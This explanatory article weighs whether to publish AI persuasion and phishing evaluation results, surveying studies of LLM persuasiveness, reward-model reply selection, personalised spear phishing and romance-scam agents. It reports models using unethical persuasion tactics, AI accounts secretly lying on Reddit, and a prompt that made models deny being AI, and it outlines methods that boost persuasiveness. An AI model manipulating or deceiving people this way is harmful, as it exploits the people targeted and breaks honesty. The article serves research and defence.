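# Publishing or withholding the results of AI persuasion and social-engineering evaluations

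## What persuasion and social-engineering evaluations produce

A persuasion evaluation tests how well an AI system changes what people believe or do. A social-engineering evaluation tests how well a system deceives people into giving something away, such as a password, a payment or access to a network. University researchers, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and AI developers such as Google DeepMind run these tests, mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The skills tested have both ordinary and harmful uses. A model that can talk someone out of a conspiracy theory may also be able to persuade people to believe one, and the ability to write a good business email can be used for fraud.

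A finished test produces a score, the instructions that the model received, the conversations, the participants' answers and sometimes a piece of software. Whoever ran the test has to decide which of these to publish. Some people argue that detailed results give manipulators a working method. Others argue that nobody should believe a claim about an AI system's persuasive power, alarming or reassuring, until outsiders have been able to check it. Both arguments depend on what the material contains.

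### Persuasion, manipulation and social engineering

Persuasion is a broad, neutral term in this field. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses it for any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. If a chatbot shows a smoker the figures on heart disease and she then sets a date to quit, it has persuaded her. This is rational persuasion because she could examine and reject the evidence.

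Harmful manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning, for example through deception or induced fear. If a chatbot urging a smoker to quit invents a medical study, or plays on her fear of orphaning her children until she stops deliberating, it has manipulated her, even though quitting is good for her. Akbulut and colleagues separate harm in the process, which manipulation always involves, from harm in the outcome, which depends on whether the attempt works and whether the result goes against the person's interests. They count deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, as a form of manipulation. They exclude coercion because it restricts a person's options by force.

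In computer security, social engineering means deceiving someone into revealing sensitive information, gaining unauthorised access, or committing fraud by winning the person's trust, according to the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One form is phishing, which NIST describes as the use of authentic-looking but bogus emails to request information or direct people to a fake website. For example, an email that appears to come from the payroll office might send an employee to a copied login page. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one recipient, and a pretext is the cover story that makes such a message plausible. Since social engineering relies on deception, it overlaps heavily with manipulation, but it has the narrower goal of obtaining something such as a password, whereas manipulation may aim only to change an opinion.

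### Conversations with human participants

The most realistic persuasion tests put the AI system in conversation with people. Participants first rate their agreement with a statement, often a policy proposal, from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them to a treatment group, whose members (the persuadees) talk with an AI system that argues for the statement, or to a control group, whose members do not. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the average shift in agreement compared with the control group, in percentage points (pp).

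In a hypothetical study, 400 people in two groups of 200 rate the statement "The city should close its centre to private cars".

| Group (invented figures) | Average before | Average after | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 42 | 54 | +12 |
| Control | 42 | 45 | +3 |

The persuasive effect is 12 − 3 = 9 pp. People's answers drift a little when they answer the same question twice, and the control group's 3-point shift estimates that drift. If individual shifts have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the difference is √(20²/200 + 20²/200) = 2, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 13 pp. Researchers often fit a regression that adjusts for each person's starting point, but they are estimating the same effect.

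An average shift of nine points could mean that every participant moved by nine points, or that a fifth of them moved by 45 and the rest didn't move. It does not mean that 9% of participants changed their minds. The shift can also result from both honest argument and trickery, and the average doesn't separate the two. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy".

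How to interpret a measured effect also depends on what the control group did. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. In the Google DeepMind study, the control group read information cards that already leaned towards one side. An effect of 9 percentage points over slanted cards would be more impressive than the same effect over a neutral chat, and a reader who has only the headline figure cannot tell which comparison produced it.

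### Simulated persuadees and tests of propensity

Human studies are expensive, and no ethics board would let researchers try to persuade volunteers to engage in terrorism. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2025) describes the resulting compromises. Researchers can show people messages written in advance, which is cheaper but loses the tailoring of a live conversation. They can ask an AI model to rate how persuasive a text would be to humans, but such ratings match human judgements poorly. They can also have a second language model play the person being persuaded.

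Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, built a test of this last type, PersuSafety. It contains 472 unethical persuasion tasks, such as financial scams and misinformation, and 100 ethically neutral ones. One model receives a goal and makes requests, and another plays the target and accepts or rejects each request, for up to 15 turns. In some experiments, the target has an assigned weakness, such as anxiety or a dislike of conflict. Human annotators check whether the persuader refused the task, and a third model scores the conversation for 15 unethical tactics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused the most tasks of the eight models tested. Its refusal rate alone would have made it look safer than it was, because it used unethical tactics to a strong degree in the tasks it accepted.

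Many researchers dispute that a simulated persuadee yields where a human would, as Kowal and colleagues note. Simulations are better evidence of what the persuading model does than of how a person would respond.

Some tests measure propensity, meaning how often a model attempts manipulation, regardless of whether the attempt works. Kowal and colleagues designed the Attempt to Persuade Eval to measure a broader category, persuasion attempts, which covers any content with the apparent goal of shaping, reinforcing or changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions. Their test covers 600 topics, from harmless facts to incitement to violence. A simulated persuadee starts out disbelieving a statement on the topic, and an evaluator model judges whether each message from the tested model is a persuasion attempt. Many of the models they tested in 2025 were willing to attempt persuasion on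 harmful topics.

In the Google DeepMind study, the frequency of manipulative behaviour did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs or actions changed. A developer could therefore truthfully report that a model seldom attempts manipulation without showing how effective the model is when someone instructs it to try.

### Phishing and scam tests

Social-engineering tests usually measure a success rate, the share of attempts in which the target did what the persuader wanted, such as clicking a link. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent phishing emails to the 7,741 employees of a German university during a security-awareness exercise. They reported a click rate of 10.0% for emails that language models had personalised from web searches, against about 4% for generic ones. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues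 (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, tested 101 participants. They reported a click rate of 54% for both fully automated spear-phishing emails and emails by human experts, against 12% for control emails.

Both tests count clicks on AI-written spear-phishing emails, but one rate is more than five times the other. The university employees had received a warning that a phishing exercise was coming, and the emails sent to them came from fairly small models that the researchers ran on their own machines. Nobody could tell from the two percentages alone whether the models, the recipients or the setting made the difference.

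Other tests measure compliance over a longer relationship or ask people what they would do. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) had 22 participants exchange messages for a week with a human operator and with an AI agent that posed as human. Compliance with requests was 46% for the agent and 18% for the human operators, a large gap but from a very small sample. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) told 180 working adults that they were reading simulated phishing emails and asked how convincing each one was and how they would respond. This avoids deceiving participants, but it measures a stated intention to click, and people may behave differently in a real inbox.

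### What there is to publish

A finished evaluation can leave nine sorts of material, listed here roughly from the least revealing to the most.

1. The headline claim is a sentence or two on what the system can do, for example that it out-persuades trained debaters. Developers often make such claims in a system card (or model card), the document they publish with a model to report its safety tests.
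2. Success rates and uncertainty are the measured results, including persuasive effects, sample sizes and confidence intervals.
3. The design and test questions cover who took part, what the control group did, which statements people rated and how the researchers analysed the answers.
4. System prompts are the standing instructions that tell the model what to argue for and by what method.
5. Tactic descriptions define the techniques that the model used or that the researchers looked for, such as guilt or false urgency, sometimes with examples and a note of how well each worked.
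6. Derived measures are numbers computed from the conversations, such as the count of factual claims in each, which researchers can share without the text.
7. Transcripts are the full text of the test conversations, including whatever participants said about themselves.
8. Transcripts with outcome labels add to each conversation a record of how far the persuadee's view or behaviour changed.
9. A model trained on this material carries its lessons in usable form; a reward model, for instance, learns from labelled conversations to predict which reply will persuade most.

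Even simple items, such as raw counts, can matter to a careful reader. Czybik and colleagues report 330 clicks, 3,310 emails sent and 3,177 delivered, along with their 10.0% click rate. They say that they calculate click rates from delivered emails, but that would give 10.4%, while dividing by emails sent gives 10.0%. The error is harmless, but readers can find it only because the paper includes the counts.

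The order is only rough, because an item can reveal a method, a person, or both. A system prompt may reveal a technique without identifying any participant or disclosing anything about them, while a transcript that exposes a participant's illness may be of little use to a manipulator. Phishing tests also don't fit the order well, since their equivalent of a transcript may be one short email. Their most sensitive item may be the program that looks up a target and writes the message, even though the program need not contain anyone's personal data.

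### Reasons for withholding, item by item

One reason to withhold material is the risk of uplift, the extra ability a would-be misuser gains from a publication beyond what was already available. Another is personal data, since participants reveal things about themselves in conversation and spear-phishing tests collect details about their targets. Consent is a separate issue from privacy, because people may have agreed to take part in a study but not to let strangers read what they wrote, even with their names removed. Researchers may also want to keep a test usable, since a developer could train a model on published questions, by accident or on purpose, and make its later scores less meaningful. A company may also have a commercial interest in keeping its methods or an unflattering result private.

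None of these reasons applies to everything in the list, so whether to publish is a separate choice for each item. Personal data is a reason to withhold transcripts but hardly a reason to withhold an average effect, and the wish to keep a test usable applies far more to its questions than to last year's scores. Czybik and colleagues published their prompts and click rates but withheld participant data to protect privacy, and code because criminals could use it directly. They offer the code on request to official security institutions and academic collaborators, after an ethical review and under confidentiality agreements. This is a partial release, which means publishing some of the material or giving it only to some people, through redaction, samples, staged release or access on request. Liu and colleagues made the code and data of their simulated test public, and the UK researchers shared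 their data, derived measures and 24 example transcripts but withheld the rest.

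## Whether published results help people who want to manipulate others

The UK AI Security Institute keeps most of its transcripts private partly because someone could use conversations labelled with their outcomes to train a more persuasive model, as Hackenburg and colleagues explain in their 2026 study. That worry concerns one kind of material. To justify withholding any given item on grounds of misuse, four claims have to hold:

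1. The item makes whoever uses it better at persuading or deceiving people.
2. A manipulator could not easily get the same help elsewhere.
3. The manipulator can use it on real people, outside a study.
4. The harm is greater than the benefit to people who defend against manipulation.

If one of these claims is false for an item, the misuse argument gives no reason to withhold it.

### Training a model on successful conversations

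In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested whether records of past conversations can make a model more persuasive. Their three experiments involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The 2026 study, which Kobi Hackenburg also led, took its prompting strategy from this one. They tried two training methods on two open models, which anyone can download and modify. One had 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the other had 405 billion.

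The simpler method was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further on chosen examples so that it imitates them. The researchers trained the open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. The persuasive effect rose by 0.26 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no change.

The other method used a reward model, and it worked like this:

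1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which an AI system had tried to persuade someone, along with that person's ratings before and after.
2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to read a conversation up to a given point and predict how far the person would move.
3. In each new conversation, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn.
4. The reward model scored the candidates, and the person saw only the one with the highest predicted effect.

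This method doesn't change the persuading model. It uses the reward model to select one of the persuading model's drafts and discard the rest.

This added 2.32 percentage points (pp) to the open models' persuasive effect, a gain of nearly a third. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues give the baseline as 7.3 pp in the later version of their paper, which *Science* accepted. The 8-billion-parameter model went from about 6 pp to about 9 pp, which put it level with or ahead of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far more expensive system to build. Frontier models, the most capable commercial systems of the time, gained an average of only 0.63 pp on a baseline of 9.8 pp, and they didn't improve at all in one of the two experiments that tested them.

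A rough calculation shows what the size of the gain depends on. Suppose the candidate replies differ in how far they would really move the person, with a standard deviation of σ points. Suppose also that the reward model's predictions correlate with those true effects at ρ, which is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. If both follow a bell curve, picking the top-scoring reply out of k candidates gains, on average,

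gain per reply = ρ × σ × m(k)

where m(k) is the expected highest value among k random draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.63 for 12 candidates and 1.87 for 20. With invented values of σ = 1 point and ρ = 0.2, picking from 12 candidates gains about a third of a point per reply. Writing more candidates helps only slowly, because going from 12 to 20 raises the gain by 15%. Better predictions help in direct proportion, and better predictions are what labelled conversations provide.

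The same formula fits the explanation Hackenburg and colleagues suggest for the frontier models. Developers train those models heavily, so the models' drafts may be similar, which leaves the reward model little to choose between (a small σ). If so, the method will also add less to open models as their developers train them more thoroughly.

Both methods relied on outcome labels, but the fine-tuned models were trained only on successful conversations, with no failures for comparison. How much someone's view changes also depends on the person and on chance, so some of the 9,000 "most persuasive" conversations were probably ordinary arguments made to unusually willing listeners. A reward model trained on tens of thousands of conversations, both successful and unsuccessful, can average out much of that variation. This suggests that a collection of impressive transcripts is less dangerous than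 a large collection with an outcome attached to each one, and that a few dozen example transcripts would be almost useless for training.

It is only a suggestion, because the researchers changed both the method and the number of conversations. Their comparison doesn't show how a reward model would do with 9,000 labelled conversations or with 1,000. They also think they understated what a reward model can do, because theirs chose only among replies written under the same prompt and might have gained more by choosing across prompts.

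Using the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims made by the open models by 2.22 percentage points. Fine-tuning them on the most successful conversations raised that share by 4.89 points but did not make the models more persuasive.

All of this concerns political opinions. Training a reward model for fraud would require records of who paid or gave up a password. A model that predicts agreement with housing policy may be poor at predicting whether someone will do either.

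### What expert humans learned from the AI that beat them

A manipulator might also learn directly from the published material. In their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues came close to testing this when they gave skilled human persuaders almost everything an evaluation can reveal about the AI that had beaten them.

The first experiment was a contest between AI and human persuaders. Each persuadee discussed one of ten UK policy positions with a randomly assigned AI or human, without being told which. They exchanged messages for two to ten turns, over a median of 14 minutes. The AI systems were commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to argue by providing information. The whole project, including a separate experiment on charitable giving, covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees.

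| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI systems beat debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four who had been world champions. The debaters voted on which positions to argue and spent about eight paid hours researching them. They also had good reason to try hard, since they were competing for a top prize of £1,000 and a bonus for each conversation.

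Forty-three of the debaters then came back for coaching. A purpose-built tool let them chat with the AI and read the prompt the researchers had given it. They could also reread their own earlier conversations, see how much each one had swayed the persuadee, and check what the AI would have said in their place at any point. They spent two four-hour sessions with the tool and then argued the same issues again.

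Coaching made the debaters write more like the AI. Their messages grew by 19%, and they made 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 percentage point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +2.5), so coaching may not have made them more persuasive. They remained 4.1 percentage points behind the AI.

This is evidence against the idea that anyone who reads a system prompt and some labelled transcripts becomes a much better persuader, but it doesn't rule out a useful gain. The confidence interval reaches 2.5 pp, about as much as the reward model added to open models. The returning debaters were already very good, and all of them received coaching, so there was no uncoached group of returning debaters to compare them with. The AI's advantage also seems to come from producing information faster than even a coached person can type, since the advantage disappeared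 when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length.

An ordinary scammer's situation differs from the debaters' in nearly every respect. The online workers in the contest had about half the persuasive effect of the debaters, so a beginner may have more to learn from the same material. A scammer can also paste in messages prepared in advance, whereas the researchers disabled pasting for everyone. A romance scam can run for weeks, and its success depends on a false identity and a request for money. Debating experience has little bearing on either. A fraudster might learn something from material from a test of deception that they would not learn from a policy debate.

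Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments included one test of lying, in which they told the 405-billion-parameter model to use made-up information. The share of inaccurate claims rose by only about 2.5 percentage points, and the model was no more persuasive than with the ordinary instruction to use information. Because the share rose so little, this was a weak test of whether fabrication makes a model more persuasive. The test also involved lies about policy, whereas most fraud depends on lies about who is writing.

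The larger difference between the debaters and a scammer is that the debaters had to learn the AI's prompt and apply it themselves, while a scammer can paste it into a chatbot. How much the prompt helps the scammer depends on what the chatbot could do without it.

### What a manipulator can already get

The table uses results from the 2025 experiments to compare ways of making a model more persuasive. The baselines differ from row to row, so it shows rough effect sizes, not a strict ranking.

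| Change | What someone copying it would need | Difference in persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to argue from facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | The wording of the prompt | +2.29 |
| Imitating successful conversations (open models) | About 9,000 transcripts chosen by outcome | +0.26, not significant |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | 56,283 labelled conversations | +2.32 |
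| Choosing replies with a reward model (frontier models) | The same | +0.63 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | Data about each persuadee | +0.43 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | Access to the newer version | +3.50 |

Changing the instruction given to a model increased its persuasiveness about as much as using a reward model that needed tens of thousands of conversations. The instruction is also public, because Hackenburg and colleagues' supplement gives the wording of all eight strategies they tested. Their abstract reports the main finding, that models persuade best when they supply many facts. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* of elections in the United States, Canada and Poland that found much the same. Withholding a prompt that says "use lots of evidence" therefore offers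 very little protection now.

Some better-known techniques did worse than having no particular strategy. These included moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which begins with long and sympathetic questions. A published list of tactics may therefore include many that don't help anyone. But detailed instructions for impersonating a particular bank's fraud department could save a criminal time and effort, and experiments on policy attitudes don't test whether they would.

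The last row of the table weakens the case for secrecy. Between August 2024 and March 2025, OpenAI changed how it trained GPT-4o, and the newer version was 3.50 percentage points more persuasive. That gain was larger than the one open models got from the reward model, and it reached every user of the product. The newer version's share of accurate claims was also more than 12 percentage points lower. If ordinary product updates can have effects of this size, a leaked prompt or a handful of transcripts adds little for anyone with access to a good commercial model.

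Labelled conversations are harder to get. Conversations in the 2025 experiments lasted nine minutes on average, so 56,283 of them would take about 8,400 hours. Paying participants £12 an hour, the approximate rate in the 2026 study, would cost about £100,000, not including questionnaires, computing or staff. A government or a well-funded political campaign could afford that, but most scammers could not or would have better uses for the money. A company that runs a sales chatbot might not need to pay anyone, because it has its own record of which conversations ended in a purchase.

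So publishing a large labelled set would mainly help people with some technical skill and little money, especially those who want to avoid commercial models. Some people do want to avoid them, because developers can refuse requests and close accounts, whereas nobody can switch off an open model on someone's own computer. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that actors with limited computing resources could use a reward model in this way. A trained reward model would be even more convenient, because its recipient could skip the data collection and the training.

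Combining model choice, prompting, training and personalisation also has a limited effect. In the 500 conversations the researchers expected to be most persuasive based on these factors, the average effect was 15.9 percentage points, compared with 9.4 for a typical condition. That is large for a single conversation, but it would still leave most people closer to their original opinion than to the opposite one. Nearly 30% of the claims in those 500 conversations were inaccurate.

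### Reaching people outside a study

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid. A manipulator first has to get people to talk, and Simon argues that this is harder than persuading them, which he calls the "easy" part. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. A campaign with $100,000 would therefore persuade about 1,330 to 2,080 voters instead of 1,000. That could matter in a close election, but the cost per voter is still well above zero, even though the software can chat with thousands of people at once.

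Suppose 2% of the people a campaign messages stay for a full conversation (an invented figure). If the model shifts those people by 6 percentage points on average, the average shift across everyone contacted is 0.12 points. Improving the model's effect to 9 points, as the reward model did for the small open model, raises that average to 0.18. Keeping the weaker model but getting 4% of people to talk raises it to 0.24. The campaign would do better to spend its effort on getting more people to talk than on training a reward model.

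Persuasion also fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with persuadees from their contest, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign that wants its effect to last until election day would have to hold its conversations shortly beforehand, or hold many of them.

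The researchers also tested whether persuasion changes what people do. They gave participants a £1 bonus, and either an AI or a professional canvasser asked them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence on average and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. Linch (2026) objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that gifts of less than a pound may be weak evidence of how people make real decisions to donate.

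Linch's analysis for the research organisation Forethought estimates that AI's real-world persuasive ability is between that of an average person and an average professional, which is lower than the experiments suggest. Linch gives more weight to an overall impression of real-world effects than to the experiments, and is moderately uncertain about the estimate. That impression is some evidence, but it would miss effective covert persuasion because nobody would notice it.

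Experiments may also understate what AI systems can do. Linch points to researchers in Zurich who secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The accounts did better than about 98% of the forum's users. When OpenAI had contractors rate written arguments, the same model, GPT-4o, placed at about the 78th percentile. The two tests measured different things, so the gap is hard to interpret. But the Reddit accounts lied freely about who they were, as real manipulators routinely do, and ethics boards seldom allow this in experiments.

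AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK institute's summary of the 2025 experiments, notes that there was little evidence at the time of anyone using such systems for malicious persuasion at scale. The 2026 study cites more recent reports of political campaigns and covert influence operations using AI to hold two-way text conversations. Those reports show that some people are trying to persuade others this way, but they don't show that the attempts succeed.

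Limited reach is much less of an obstacle to fraud than to political persuasion. A political campaign has to shift thousands of opinions to change a result, whereas a scammer who gets one reply in 10,000 may make a profit. Scammers can also already reach people through channels such as email and dating sites. If the persuasive effect wears off after a month, the victim has already lost the money. Evidence that political persuasion is hard to scale is therefore a poor reason to release material that would help someone run a scam.

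### People cannot be updated like software

Computer security researchers have long published dangerous knowledge. When they find a flaw in a web browser, they usually tell the company that makes it and publish the details once a fix is ready. Criminals can read those details too, but they can't use the flaw against computers that have installed the update. Publication works reasonably well here because a small group of engineers can fix the flaw for nearly everyone.

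No software update can fix a weakness in human judgement. If a test shows that a fake deadline makes employees hand over their passwords, each employee would have to hear about the tactic, remember it, and recognise it on a busy afternoon when the message seems to come from the boss. A criminal can start using it on the day of publication. Publishing a persuasion tactic therefore favours attackers more than publishing most software flaws does.

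It isn't clear that people should want to become resistant to factual argument. The AI systems in these experiments persuaded people mainly by supplying information, and anyone who learned to ignore it would also ignore good evidence. But some of that information was false, so people need a way to tell which claims to believe.

The evidence on that point is discouraging. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the accuracy of persuaders' claims with what persuadees thought of their partners. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. Feeling that one had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The researchers also cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

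However, a label that names the author is different from a warning about a method. Psychologists call it inoculation when people are shown a weakened example of a manipulative technique and told how it works, so that they recognise it later. Publishing tactics would do the most good if inoculation worked against AI persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this training in either study. Their results show that people don't spot false claims unaided, but not whether they could learn to. Teaching people to recognise a fake deadline, which looks much the same from one scam to the next, would be easier than teaching them to spot a false statistic among the roughly 37 factual claims the AI made in an average conversation.

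Organisations are easier to protect from manipulation than individuals. If a company learns that staff approve payments when a message seems to come from the chief executive, it can require a second person to confirm every large transfer by phone. That stops the fraud even when the first employee believes the message. The company can design such a rule from a description of the tactic, without the prompt that produced the message.

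Published results also help developers and governments decide which risks to focus on. Before the 2025 experiments, much of the public worry was about AI systems that use personal data to tailor arguments to each person. Tailoring added less than half a percentage point, while training and prompting added several times as much. The result for the small open model means that restrictions on the largest commercial systems cannot be the only safeguard. And if listeners can't screen out false claims, as the 2026 study suggests, then the accuracy of AI persuasion depends on the companies that train and deploy the models. Policymakers could draw these conclusions from average effects and a description of the method, without seeing any labelled transcripts.

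### Detectors that can also train persuaders

Defenders could use software too, such as an email program that recognises manipulative writing, warns the reader, and offers to reword the message in neutral language. To do this well, the program would need to predict how persuasive a text is.

A reward model does the same thing. Anyone with a good predictor can have a language model write a dozen versions of a message and send the one that scores highest. The two uses need the same training data and possibly the same program.

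People who work on AI safety have argued over whether such predictors should exist. Some say that every improvement in measuring persuasion adds directly to a dangerous capability. They also doubt that a special test is necessary, since people would presumably notice if AI systems were becoming more persuasive. Others reply that people might notice the effect without knowing its cause. For instance, a repressive government could build a persuasion system on an open model and use it to message people on social media. Detection is also one of the few uses of this work that helps the people being targeted. Even so, supporters of the research were willing to consider keeping improved predictors private and showing them only to safety organisations.

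That compromise makes most sense for predictors trained on outcomes, because they give an attacker information that was expensive to collect. A filter trained to recognise known scam emails is much less useful to an attacker, because it detects whether a message resembles a scam, not whether the scam would succeed.

Restricting a predictor to a few safety organisations also prevents it from protecting anyone's inbox. If an email provider builds it into a product, attackers can open an account and test their drafts against it without seeing the program itself. The provider could slow them down by limiting how many messages an account can check and by showing a plain warning instead of a numerical score.

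### Success rates on their own

A success rate alone, such as a persuasive effect of 13 percentage points, doesn't show readers how to manipulate people. Publishing it could still draw attention to AI as a tool for manipulation. A fraudster who had never thought of using a chatbot might try one after reading that AI raised three times as much money as professional fundraisers.

Published results might give criminals the idea of using AI to manipulate people, but this is difficult to test because nobody can observe which fraudsters would have stayed ignorant without them. The concern was more plausible a few years ago than it is now. News reports regularly discuss AI scams and AI influence on elections, and anyone can test a chatbot's persuasiveness for free, so one more published percentage is unlikely to give a criminal the idea.

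Rates become more useful to a manipulator when they compare methods. A would-be trainer could learn which approach to skip from the figures of 0.26 pp for imitation and 2.32 pp for a reward model, and could save months of work. If an evaluator has found an unusually effective technique that isn't yet public, naming it and reporting how much it adds reveals more than an overall average does. The evaluator could publish the overall result and describe the technique only in general terms, although outside researchers would then find it harder to judge whether the comparison was fair.

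Withholding the rates themselves would leave governments and the public to rely on rumour and on developers' own descriptions of their products. Linch judges that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. Some of the figures might also discourage misuse. A campaign manager who reads that a 13-point shift shrank to about 2 points within a year has a reason to spend the money on something else.

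## Phishing and scam tests, where the test material can be used as an attack

The published record of a phishing test can contain working copies of the attack. A phishing email works without any conversation, so anyone with a copy can change the link and send it to a thousand people. A phone scammer can read a published call script aloud just as easily. A transcript in which an AI changes someone's mind about housing policy is harder to reuse, because the AI's replies answer what one person said and would soon sound odd to somebody else.

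A fake notice from a company's payroll office has hardly any honest uses outside security training, unlike an argument about rents. A tailored phishing message may also name the recipient's real employer, colleague and project. Publishing such a message would expose the recipient and the colleague, and readers could send it to the recipient as written.

Replacing real names with invented ones protects the people named but leaves a template that others can use. A vague message about a staff benefits website would suit thousands of companies, even though it exposes nobody. A message about one employee's current project could harm that employee but is of little use against anyone else.

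### Personalised emails in a disclosed survey

Francia and colleagues faced both problems in their September 2026 study, in which 180 US working adults rated phishing emails they knew were simulated. Each participant entered their name, employer, job title, responsibilities, a coworker's first name and a short description of a project they shared with that coworker. The survey software sent these details to GPT-4o, which wrote each participant eight emails, two at each of four levels of detail. Participants rated how convincing each email was from 0 to 100, then chose whether to open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it. Four emails failed to generate, which left 1,436 ratings.

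| What GPT-4o knew about the participant | Average convincingness | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace only | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

The clearest difference is between the top and bottom rows. Francia and colleagues estimate that the odds of choosing the link were 2.29 times as high with full detail as with the workplace alone (95% confidence interval 1.52 to 3.43). Odds are the chance of choosing the link divided by the chance of not choosing it, so the raw percentages give a ratio of (0.430 ÷ 0.570) ÷ (0.319 ÷ 0.681), or about 1.6. The published estimate is higher because it describes the change for a given person, and people differed widely in how readily they chose the link. The differences between the two middle levels and the lowest level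 could be due to chance.

Participants said they would click on emails that mentioned only the workplace about three quarters as often as on the most personal ones (31.9% versus 43.0%). So in this survey, most of the effect came from material that an attacker could send to anyone at the same company. The percentages are weak evidence of how people would treat real email, partly because participants saw no genuine emails among the fakes.

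The study also produced advice that defenders can use without seeing the test emails. Among participants who did not choose the link, the share who would report the message fell from 37% at the lowest level of detail to 28% at the highest. The share who would delete it, which warns nobody else in the company, rose from 14% to 20%. Personal details also backfired when they were wrong or vague, and about a third of participants' comments on personalisation were negative. Of 62 comments about the channel, 58 were negative, often because a real request of that kind would have come by phone or through an internal system. Francia and colleagues recommend teaching staff that personal details prove nothing about a sender. Staff should check requests through a website or contact they already know, and employers should make reporting quick.

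The researchers committed to publishing their analysis code, the ratings with identifying details removed, the survey questions and the rules they used to sort participants' comments. They withheld participant data, raw emails tied to real workplaces, ready-to-use prompts and any tool for sending phishing emails. They did this to protect the privacy of participants and their coworkers, to avoid harming the organisations named, and to reduce the risk that attackers would use the material. As a result, outsiders cannot repeat the analyses that depend on participants' demographics or written comments.

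The restriction on prompts is looser than it sounds, because the paper prints the full prompt with placeholders for the personal details, which would take a minute to fill in. However, hiding the prompt would have protected very few people, since it is mostly a plain request for short emails using the details supplied, and most people who wanted such a prompt could write one. The paper also prints four emails that one participant saw, with invented names and workplaces. An attacker could copy their structure but would gain little beyond what the same chatbot could write on request.

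### What other scam studies released

Gressel and colleagues published more of their method, although their test was closer to a real scam. In their romance-scam experiment, the AI agent and the human operators both followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks and chats with victims. On the last day, each asked the participant to install an app. A real scammer would have used a fraudulent investment platform, but the researchers used harmless apps and kept all conversations platonic. They told participants that both partners were people, then told them the truth afterwards and offered to delete their data.

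Gressel and colleagues' paper includes the instructions given to the partners, details of the AI's invented identities, and the short instruction that made commercial models deny being AI. They withheld the identities of their interviewees, 145 insiders from scam operations and five victims. Most of the insiders were low-level workers, and traffickers had forced many of them into the job. The researchers made no audio or video recordings, and they changed or generalised identifying details in their notes. They also told the major AI vendors that existing safeguards had failed. Three widely used moderation filters had flagged none of the romance-scam conversations. The researchers present the study as a warning that scammers could automate much of their work.

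*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of how people perceive AI-generated voices in phone scams, limited its test material before there was anything to publish. Participants heard AI-generated and human recordings of the opening of a scam call, and the clips stopped before the caller would ask for money or information. The researchers told participants in advance what they would hear, and left out the request to avoid distressing them. This also meant they did not have to create a complete scam call. However, such clips can show whether a voice sounds human but not whether anyone would have handed over a password.

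| Study | Material published | Material withheld or never created | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Francia and colleagues | Prompt with placeholders, altered emails | Participant data, raw emails, sending tools | Privacy and misuse |
| Czybik and colleagues | Prompts, click rates | Participant data; code, except on request | Privacy and misuse |
| Gressel and colleagues | Instructions to the scam partners, details of the personas | Interviewees' identities | Anonymity |
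| *Can You Tell It's AI?* | Results for the whole group | Everything after the opening of a call | Avoiding distress |

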